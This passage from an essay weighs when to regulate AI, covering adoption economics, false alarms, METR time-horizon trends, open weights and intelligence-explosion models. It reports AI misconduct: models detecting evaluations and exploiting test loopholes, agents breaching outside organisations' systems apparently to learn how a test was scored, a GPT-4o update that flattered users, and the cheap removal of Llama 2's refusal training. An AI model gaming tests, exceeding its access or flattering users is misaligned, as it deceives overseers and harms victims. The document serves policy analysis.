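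Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. An industry should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology, and that loss usually shrinks as people grow more confident that the technology is safe. In the paper's main example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times the industry's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming is still about 8%, and by the paper's formula only about 3% of industries should have switched.

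If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The better technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, and because delaying it a few years sacrifices relatively little if most of its benefits lie far in the future.

These numbers are too sensitive to the discount rate to be taken literally. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year. At that rate, a permanent loss is worth about 71 times its first year's value if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. At a discount rate of 5%, the multiples would be about 42 and 83. The odd result also reverses in industries where the damage would be smaller than what the new technology produces, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions.

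Acemoglu and Lensman's finding about private companies depends less on the exact numbers. Companies adopt a new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage they cause. The wrong industries may also adopt it first, since AI-made disinformation could be profitable for social media companies even if it was disastrous for democracy. Taxing all industries at the same rate would slow adoption but could not change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough, and letting the others decide whether to use it.

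Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes the assumption that people learn about the danger by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he argues that they may discover harm only by using a technology. In the two-period example, the alternative to using the technology in the first period would then be never using it, and using it would be right as long as H was below 190. Gans finds that fast adoption can be best even when people expect it to do more harm than good at first, because they will learn from it and can stop.

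His argument is much weaker when society cannot reverse adoption. In his model, if the possible harm is four times the benefit and both periods count equally, immediate full adoption is right up to a 40% chance of harm when it can be reversed, but only up to about 14% when it cannot. Partial adoption, such as a trial in a few places, may then be better than full adoption or none.

Historical cases support both sides. Massengill could have found out that its elixir was poisonous without selling any, but regulators learned how dangerous early airbags were mostly from real crashes. Faster adoption doesn't reveal a slow harm much sooner. If ten times as many people had worked with asbestos in 1900, ten times as many would have died of mesothelioma, but the typical case would still have taken 40 years to appear.

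In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) adds that liability often works better than early bans, because companies that expect to pay for harm take it into account even while it is uncertain. But he assumes that the harm is never larger than what the technology would produce after two successful rounds of research. This rules out a catastrophe, so his result supports liability only for the ordinary harms where Shavell's tests already favour it. His example of heavy-water nuclear reactors shows how hard it can be to reverse course. They were initially cheaper to run than light-water reactors and probably safer, but the light-water design won because the developers of nuclear submarines had chosen it.

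### The case for trial and error

Some critics think early rules can make societies less safe. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that nobody can foresee most dangers, and that people become safer by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. In his view, a rule that forbids trials until they are proven safe also prevents discoveries that would have made people safer. Even a risky new drug, for example, may replace a worse one. Wildavsky thought societies should spend less on predicted dangers, most of which never happen, and more on resilience, the general ability to cope with trouble. His main example was wealth, because rich countries lose fewer people to earthquakes and epidemics.

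The American policy analyst Adam Thierer turned this outlook into a proposal in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks governments should let people try a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. His favourite example is the internet, which the US government mostly left alone in the 1990s. The history of steamboats and cars also supports his view, since both were becoming safer well before Congress passed effective safety laws.

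Wildavsky and Thierer both oppose the *precautionary principle*, which has a mild and a strong form. Governments adopted a mild form at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, agreeing that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Arrow and Fisher's work supports this. The strong form requires innovators to show that something is safe before they do it. Reason's *Elon Musk Is Wrong about Artificial Intelligence and the Precautionary Principle*, a reply to Musk's speech to the governors, sums up the principle as "Never do anything for the first time." This summary had some basis, because Musk had said that regulators should tell developers to make sure AI is safe before they go ahead.

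The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames opposition to the precautionary principle on vested interests, and on scientists who want very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. But neither explanation addresses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that the strong form of the principle contradicts itself. Banning a technology also has uncertain and possibly dangerous consequences, so the principle forbids the ban as well as the technology.

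Slow drug approval gives the critics their best evidence. In 1973, Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 amendments. The number fell in Britain too, so the amendments can't explain the whole decline. But William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, found that many drugs reached British patients years before they reached Americans, a difference that became known as the *drug lag*. British doctors were using the beta blocker propranolol for angina in the mid-1960s, but the FDA did not approve that use until 1973.

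People who die because a drug hasn't been approved are as hard to identify as the people a rule saves. An official who approves a dangerous drug may have to explain the decision to Congress, while one who delays a good drug rarely hears about it from anyone, so officials have an incentive to approve drugs too slowly.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while harmful drugs approved under the new system had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. This is strong evidence that the FDA had been too slow, but it doesn't support waiting for harm, because Congress reduced the drug lag by funding faster checks before sale. Few of the FDA's critics want to return to the rules under which Massengill sold its elixir.

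Critics also warn that large companies capture regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors, and people have said that railway companies backed the Locomotive Acts for much the same reason. Even a rule written without industry influence can favour large companies, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over more sales. After Europe's data-protection law took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15%, and the remaining business became more concentrated, with Google gaining share.

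But capture can also happen when regulators act late or not at all. The Ethyl Corporation profited greatly from American officials' decision not to ban leaded petrol, and Britain hardly enforced its asbestos rules, although they came long after the first deaths. Liability after harm can also discourage innovation. Gans cites a study that found a 35% fall in medical implant patents when it seemed that courts might extend liability for implants.

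Broughel, who works for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the critics' case to AI in *Rules for Robots*. He borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from a former head of the EPA to describe rules that officials write before they understand the problem. He complains that many people who propose AI agencies and licences don't explain what problem these would solve or how. He would accept regulation where existing law is inadequate and markets are clearly failing.

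Broughel's complaint is fair, and it applies to any early rule whose supporters cannot say how it would prevent harm. But trial and error works only when people can survive, notice and correct the errors, which are the conditions in premise 2. Thierer effectively concedes this by making an exception for serious harm. He and supporters of early AI rules therefore disagree mostly about how much evidence should count as a compelling case and who should have to provide it.

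### How often are early alarms false?

If governments often restrict harmless things, early rules will be expensive even when each one looks sensible. Hansen and Tickner looked for examples. Their study, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, is a chapter in the 2013 volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. For the first volume, the editors had asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution, but found none of the suggestions suitable.

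Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged false alarms and checked them against later scientific reviews. Most of the cases came from a few authors who think governments and the public overreact to risks. Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm as false only if a government had acted on it and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

Only four cases qualified. The US government vaccinated millions of people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. It was slow to allow companies to irradiate food to kill bacteria. And in 1971 it encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it overestimated the damage from a fungus. In about a third of the 88 cases, such as acid rain, the risk was real. In another third, including the health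 effects of mobile phones, Hansen and Tickner thought scientists had not settled the question. In most of the rest, either no government had acted on the alarm or the critics had considered only part of the risk.

Four out of 88 is a low number, especially since critics of regulation chose most of the cases. But it isn't the error rate of early regulation, because nobody knows how many precautionary rules there have been. The definition also keeps the number down by counting every unsettled case as not false, and an opinion piece published by Cambridge Network objects that the confidence levels in the analysis are subjective. If only the four false alarms and the roughly 30 real risks are counted, about one in eight was false. The definition also excludes a common kind of bad rule, one that spends far too much on a small but real risk.

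Hansen and Tickner also leave out most of the drug lag. They count the FDA's slowness over irradiated food as a false alarm. By the same standard, every good drug that the FDA held back for years over a suspected danger that turned out not to exist should also count, and there may well have been many. Nuclear power is another doubtful case. They exclude the long halt in building American reactors because cost and radioactive waste were also reasons for it, but they don't estimate how many people died from burning coal instead. Their study refutes the claim that governments routinely restrict harmless things because of passing scares, but not the claim that they approve good things too slowly.

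Early rules can be right even when false alarms are frequent, because how bad each mistake is matters as much as how often it happens. In the two-period example, nine out of ten alarms are false, but holding the technology back is still right if H is over 100 and the test is good.

The swine flu programme was the most harmful of the four false alarms. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and one died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme because the vaccine appeared to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves. They had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The government spent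 roughly as much on the resulting lawsuits as it had on the programme.

One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This would have let officials delay vaccination, which can't be reversed, until they knew more. Other officials worried, with some reason, that distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. In 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the main outbreaks, and that epidemic killed about 70,000 Americans. Buying the vaccine was therefore a reasonable precaution, even though the alarm was false. Vaccinating 40 million people before the virus had spread is harder to defend.

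## What machine learning changes

Regulating cars late was bearable partly because they changed slowly and their harms were fairly easy to see, trace and correct. Premise 3 is that machine learning weakens conditions like these. AI does change much faster than cars did. But whether people can see, trace and correct its harms depends largely on who runs the model, and some AI companies can correct a fault far faster than any carmaker can.

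### How quickly models change

METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures their progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, however quickly the model finishes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do a set of tasks and times them. AI agents, models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, then try each task six times. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve relating success rate to task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

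The curve has the form 1/(1 + (t/H)^k), where t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate of H as about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The same model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes.

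METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. Its older set of tasks had given 165 days for the same period, so part of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks.

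If a time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) over a regulatory lag of L months. Over a four-year lag, a seven-month doubling time gives a factor of 2^(48/7), or about 116, and a four-month doubling time gives a factor of 2^12, or 4,096.

| Regulatory lag | Growth if doubling every seven months | Growth if doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
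| One year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Four years | 116 times | 4,096 times |

Suppose models can do tasks that take a person an hour when a legislature starts work on a rule. Four years later, at the slower rate, they could do tasks that take a person about three working weeks. At the faster rate, with task length doubling every four months, they could do tasks that take about two working years. Four years would be quick for a rule, since OSHA took nearly eight on average to issue a significant workplace standard. Over that longer period, the faster rate would multiply task length by about ten million, which should not be taken as a forecast. These calculations also assume a constant rate, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

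For regulation, METR's chart of task length is useful mainly as a sign of how different the models may be by the time a rule takes effect. It does not measure danger, so a model that can do tasks 116 times as long is not 116 times as dangerous. A blackmail letter that takes a minute to write can do more harm than an audit that takes weeks. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart also doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is.

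### Problems with the measure

Even as a measure of ability, the time horizon has serious limits. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable for the tasks it used until autumn 2026, because too few of them were long enough. Lower estimates are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

The same proportional increase in task length can also bring different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so progress can be uneven even when the doubling time is steady.

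The tasks are also tidier than most work. They mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether the agent succeeded. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that when METR introduced the measure, no model had succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

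METR tried to deal with some of these problems in November 2026 by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

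In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark with what AI companies report about their own work. He calculates that agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict.

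OpenAI's figures show rapid change, although Naam is right that benchmark results transfer poorly to real work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours in October, up from 23% of tasks half as long in March. The length of task they could complete at that fairly low success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. Researchers may have learned to choose tasks that suit the agents, which would exaggerate the change.

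AI therefore fails the test of stability even on a cautious estimate. If the doubling time were two years, the time horizon would still quadruple during a four-year lag. The airbag rule still suited cars after 29 years, but a rule that names a particular AI danger, or a particular test for it, may be out of date before it takes effect. Broader rules can last longer. The 1938 drug Act still covered thalidomide 22 years later because it applied to every new medicine.

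### Finding out what a model can do

A car's designers decide what it will do, so an inspector can start from the drawings. The developers of a machine-learning model have to find out by experiment what it can do, and they can miss a lot. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues took a model that OpenAI had already released and told it to think step by step before answering a set of arithmetic problems. Its score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, although the model had not changed.

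Developers and government institutes now test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release. These tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it will in use. Car emissions tests depend on the same condition, which Volkswagen deliberately violated. From about 2008 it sold diesel cars with software that detected an official test and fully controlled pollution only while the test lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers noticed the excess by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and American regulators exposed the deception in 2015.

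An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts and prompts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's best model, would rate the test as the likelier test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

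A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently in it. When Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the conversations produced by an automated auditor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that accompanied this suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more often. In February 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much of this suspicion in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not think it could learn much about the model's intentions without substantial further experiments.

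The same month, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable testing before release had become harder because models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go undetected until after release. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report.

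Tests are still useful. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They acted before anyone was known to have died, whereas the asbestos companies did not take similar precautions after Lucy Deane's report. The main difficulty is interpreting reassuring results. A model that shows a dangerous ability in a test has that ability, but a model that doesn't show it may still have it, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have held back.

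### Who did it, and who finds out

Several AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September.

OpenAI traced a much larger attack within about a week. Its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

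On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. In September Google confirmed breaches from May. In both cases, at least three months passed between the earliest breaches and the disclosure.

These delays are short by historical standards. Staff at General Motors knew of a faulty ignition switch for about a decade before the company recalled the cars in 2014, and the fault killed at least 124 people. The Hugging Face case also shows that investigators can sometimes trace an AI agent's actions better than a driver's. METR could read messages that the agents had written to one another, while crash investigators have no such record of a driver's thoughts.

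The attack was also a warning shot, a limited and visible incident that reveals a danger before it causes much greater harm. OpenAI reports that its documented work on safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) grew by 77% between January and September 2026, and that this growth sped up significantly after the incident. People learned from early airbags and midair collisions in much the same way, but far more people died.

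But tracing an agent depends on its records, and usually only the company that runs it has them. A victim may see that someone has broken in without knowing which company to ask. During the 84 days in the Medicare case, the Australian government could not investigate or warn anyone, though OpenAI may not have noticed anything for part of that time. American carmakers, by contrast, have to report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of identifying it. The usual delay is probably longer than the known ones, because the record omits breaches that no company has found or admitted.

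Outside investigators do not fully solve this problem. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of research and not the breaches. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. The reason may be good, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see.

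Some harms are hard to trace even with complete records. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that AI harm often emerges from interactions among models, companies, users and regulations, and may appear late and far from its source. For example, a bank's lending model, the data it buys and the bonuses it pays its managers might each look acceptable but together cut off a poor neighbourhood from loans.

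Paz thinks regulators cannot list such harms in advance, and that companies will design their products around whatever risk categories the law sets. His argument is theoretical and not specific to machine learning, and it also counts against many early rules. If he is right, regulators need to keep monitoring AI systems in use, whether or not they also control them before release.

### Switching a model off

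Many customers use a hosted model, which the developer runs on computers it owns or rents and customers reach over the internet. The developer can log what the model does, change it, restrict it or switch it off. This almost eliminates the turnover stage of the regulatory lag, which took 15 to 20 years for cars without airbags.

OpenAI withdrew one faulty update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update, released on 25 April 2025, made the underlying model, GPT-4o, flatter users and agree with them too readily. Users complained, and on 28 April the company began restoring the earlier version. It could do this without finding customers or persuading them to visit a dealer, as carmakers had to in the Takata airbag recall, which was still unfinished after more than five years.

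The same arrangement lets a bad update reach every user almost at once. Switching off a model does not recover data it has stolen or restore a reputation it has ruined. People also become attached to particular models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A hospital that had built its appointments system around a model would have better reasons to object. Entrenchment therefore remains a problem because developers may be unwilling to withdraw a model, even though they are still technically able to.

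A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, gives up this control. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer seeing what it does. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum, and Meta could not get the copies back. FDA inspectors recovered nearly all of Massengill's elixir in 1937, but they were looking for physical bottles, which, unlike weights, could not be copied for free.

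A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but users may be able to undo that training. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of this protection from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Later safeguards may be harder to remove, but if researchers find a way around them after publication, the developer can fix the problem only in a new version, which criminals won't download.

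Published weights also have benefits. Independent researchers can examine the model closely, and businesses can use it without depending on a company that might change it or raise the price. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting the publication of powerful models' weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

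That recommendation keeps open the option of restricting later models, but it can't affect those already published. Arrow and Fisher's argument about irreversible choices supports caution here, since a developer that waits can still publish next year. People will often learn something in the meantime, because the best hosted models have usually been ahead of the best published ones, so people can see what a hosted model does before anyone can download an equivalent. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that this gap averaged about three months. OSHA usually took much longer than that just to propose a standard.

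### How much evidence to wait for

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an *evidence dilemma*. AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The *International AI Safety Report (2025)*, the previous year's edition, stressed that capabilities can advance suddenly and unexpectedly. It noted that some measures already in use take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, while others require developers to show that a model is safe before release.

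The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's but does not depend on entrenchment. Even if everyone could easily give up a model, regulators who had finally gathered good evidence about it might find that its successor behaved differently.

In response to the dilemma, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy should follow scientific understanding, not hype, and help produce the evidence it needs. Governments could encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm once systems are in use, and protect outside researchers from legal threats when they look for faults. These measures cost fairly little and would be useful whether or not AI turned out to be dangerous.

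Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence leads people to systematically neglect some risks, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and an unprecedented harm has left no data. They add that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation.

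The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and his co-authors also want governments to begin by gathering evidence, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would help. The groups differ in emphasis over how a government should respond to a severe danger that nobody has yet confirmed. The history of leaded petrol supports Casper's side, since people breathed the lead for another half a century after the 1925 committee asked for more research. But the swine flu programme shows the risk of acting on thin evidence. Casper and his co-authors do not settle how little evidence is enough, and a government that needed none could ban anything.

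The right amount of evidence depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could correct it. A hosted chatbot that flatters people can be sold with fairly little proof of safety, because users will notice the fault and the company can remove it within days. Once a developer has published a model's weights, proof of a dangerous ability may come too late. Waiting for proof is also a poor policy when a model might conceal a severe danger in tests, because the harm itself could be the first convincing evidence.

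Premise 3 is therefore only partly true. Machine learning makes the technology much less stable and reassuring test results less reliable. Published weights make problems harder to correct than they ever were in cars, but hosting makes them easier to correct. Agents' records can also make harm easier to trace, if somebody keeps them and shows them to the people harmed.

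## AI self-improvement: what it is and how far it has gone

Premise 4 is that self-improvement could make the conditions for waiting to regulate much weaker than they already are. Whether this is true depends partly on what AI companies have automated so far. People use "self-improvement" for anything from a programmer's coding assistant to a machine that designs its own successor, which makes the question hard to discuss.

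AI self-improvement can mean three things. In the first, AI tools speed up human researchers, who still decide what to try and do most of the work. For example, a programmer might ask a model to find the bug that keeps crashing a training run. In the second, directed research, a person sets the question and judges the answer, but an AI system does the work in between, such as spending a night testing ten ways to filter the training data. In the third, a self-sustaining loop, AI systems need no human researchers, and progress keeps speeding up because each generation is better at building the next.

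The loop combines two claims, that people are unnecessary and that progress accelerates, and either could be true without the other. A laboratory run entirely by machines might progress more slowly every year as the easy discoveries ran out. *Self-sustaining acceleration*, as defined in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), does not require that people leave. It occurs when AI systems are enough to speed up progress while the number of human researchers, the computing power and other outside inputs stay the same.

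Two of these economists work at METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, and in July they summarised the confusion over terms in a research note. Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any case in which AI helps to improve AI, while others reserve the term for growth faster than exponential or for research done without people (METR, 2026). Experts who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether self-improvement began years ago or has not yet begun.

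### Good's argument and a simple model

The British mathematician I. J. Good described AI self-improvement in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

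Machines that can design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, though Good wrote that they "unquestionably" would. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some ability scale and designs one that scores 150. If each later improvement is half the size of the one before, the next machines score 175 and 187.5, and none ever reaches 200. Every machine designs a better one, but there is no explosion. Whether one happens depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find compared with how quickly the machines get better at finding them.

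Eth and Davidson (2025) turned this comparison into a simple model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They assume that AI systems can do all the research needed to improve AI software, and that they run on a fixed set of computers. If those computers can run one AI researcher, and it doubles the software's efficiency in two months, the same computers can then run two. The next doubling takes more work because the easiest improvements have already been made. If it takes six months of work, the two researchers need three months, so progress slows. If it takes three months of work, they need a month and a half, so progress speeds up. The threshold is four months of work, twice as much as the first doubling, which the two researchers finish in two months, so the pace stays the same.

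More generally, let S be the level of the software, meaning how much research AI systems can do on a fixed set of computers, and let E be all the research effort ever put into it. In the model, S is proportional to E^r, so r is the number of times S doubles when E doubles once. Doubling S requires multiplying E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

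Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, is exponential if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 30 days, roughly the pace Eth and Davidson imagine just after full automation. Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
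| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 435 days | 4.4 years |
| 0.88 | 1.1 times | 70 days | 16 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 days | 10 months |
| 1.18 | 0.9 times | 12 days | 6.5 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 11 hours | 80 days |

Progress can be fast at first even when r is below 1. At an r of 0.7, the software improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in the best AI systems at the time, which came partly from more and better chips.

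The model assumes that AI does all the research. It doesn't describe AI companies today, where people still do part of the research and doubling the software therefore doesn't double the research workforce. The model also assumes that r stays constant, that ten AI researchers working for a month achieve as much as one working for ten months, and that a shortage of computing power never delays an experiment. At r = 3, it implies infinitely many doublings within about 81 days, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero, because even perfect software can do only so much on a given set of computers, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

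### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before anyone has automated AI research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on work by Epoch AI, which measured effort by counting the people who published papers. For image recognition, Epoch's central estimate of r is 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. For four other kinds of software, which Eth and Davidson consider less relevant to frontier models, the central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under given constraints), 1.6 for reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

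Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimates of r. They think r could double if they count improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools, and double again if they count new abilities as well as greater efficiency. This gives them a best guess of about 1 to 4. They cut that range to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, while AI researchers confined to a fixed set of computers would not. They estimate a 30% to 60% chance that progress would accelerate under these conditions if people do not step in to slow it down.

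This range includes both slowing and accelerating progress. At r = 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, while at r = 2 it takes about 30% less time. The adjustments are also educated guesses. More published studies would not necessarily make the estimates more reliable, because studies can share sources. For example, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, models the loop in more detail, but says that both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

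Cunningham and colleagues measure effort more broadly, counting the computers used for experiments as well as people. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, meaning that training a model to a given ability takes a third as much computing power as it did the year before. Staff numbers and the supply of chips have also roughly tripled each year. If inputs and efficiency grow at the same rate, r is about 1, which is the dividing line. But estimates of efficiency growth go as high as tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.

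### Computing power and other bottlenecks

AI research depends on experiments, which need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of its models, while most of the rest went to experiments. If researchers spend half of each project waiting for results, an AI system that did the other half instantly would only double the pace.

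Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could partly get around this. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A large AI workforce could check experiments for mistakes before running them and stop unpromising ones early. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that researchers may learn less from experiments on small models as the best models grow, and useful experiments would then need more computing power.

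Nobody has good evidence on how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative cost of the two, and their findings were inconclusive. An experiment that gave some research teams more staff and others more computing power would be more informative, but only an AI company could run it.

Another problem is that some discoveries help only very large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress multiplied training efficiency by about 1.5 a year for small training runs and 2.5 for the largest. Automated researchers with a fixed set of computers might therefore invent methods that they could not use until someone bought more machines. But researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they knew more computers were coming and looked for methods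 that would use them. If the supply of computers stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of methods.

Training a frontier model may also take several months, and the model cannot start work until training ends. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use some of its gains in efficiency to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs can fit into eight months. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), considers what happens if training time stops shrinking. If each cycle of improvement takes at least a week, for example, at most 52 cycles fit into a year, and ability cannot become infinite in that time. It could still grow faster than exponentially, because each cycle could bring a larger improvement than the last. Ord's argument rules out the most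 extreme version of the explosion, but the milder version could still be hard to keep up with.

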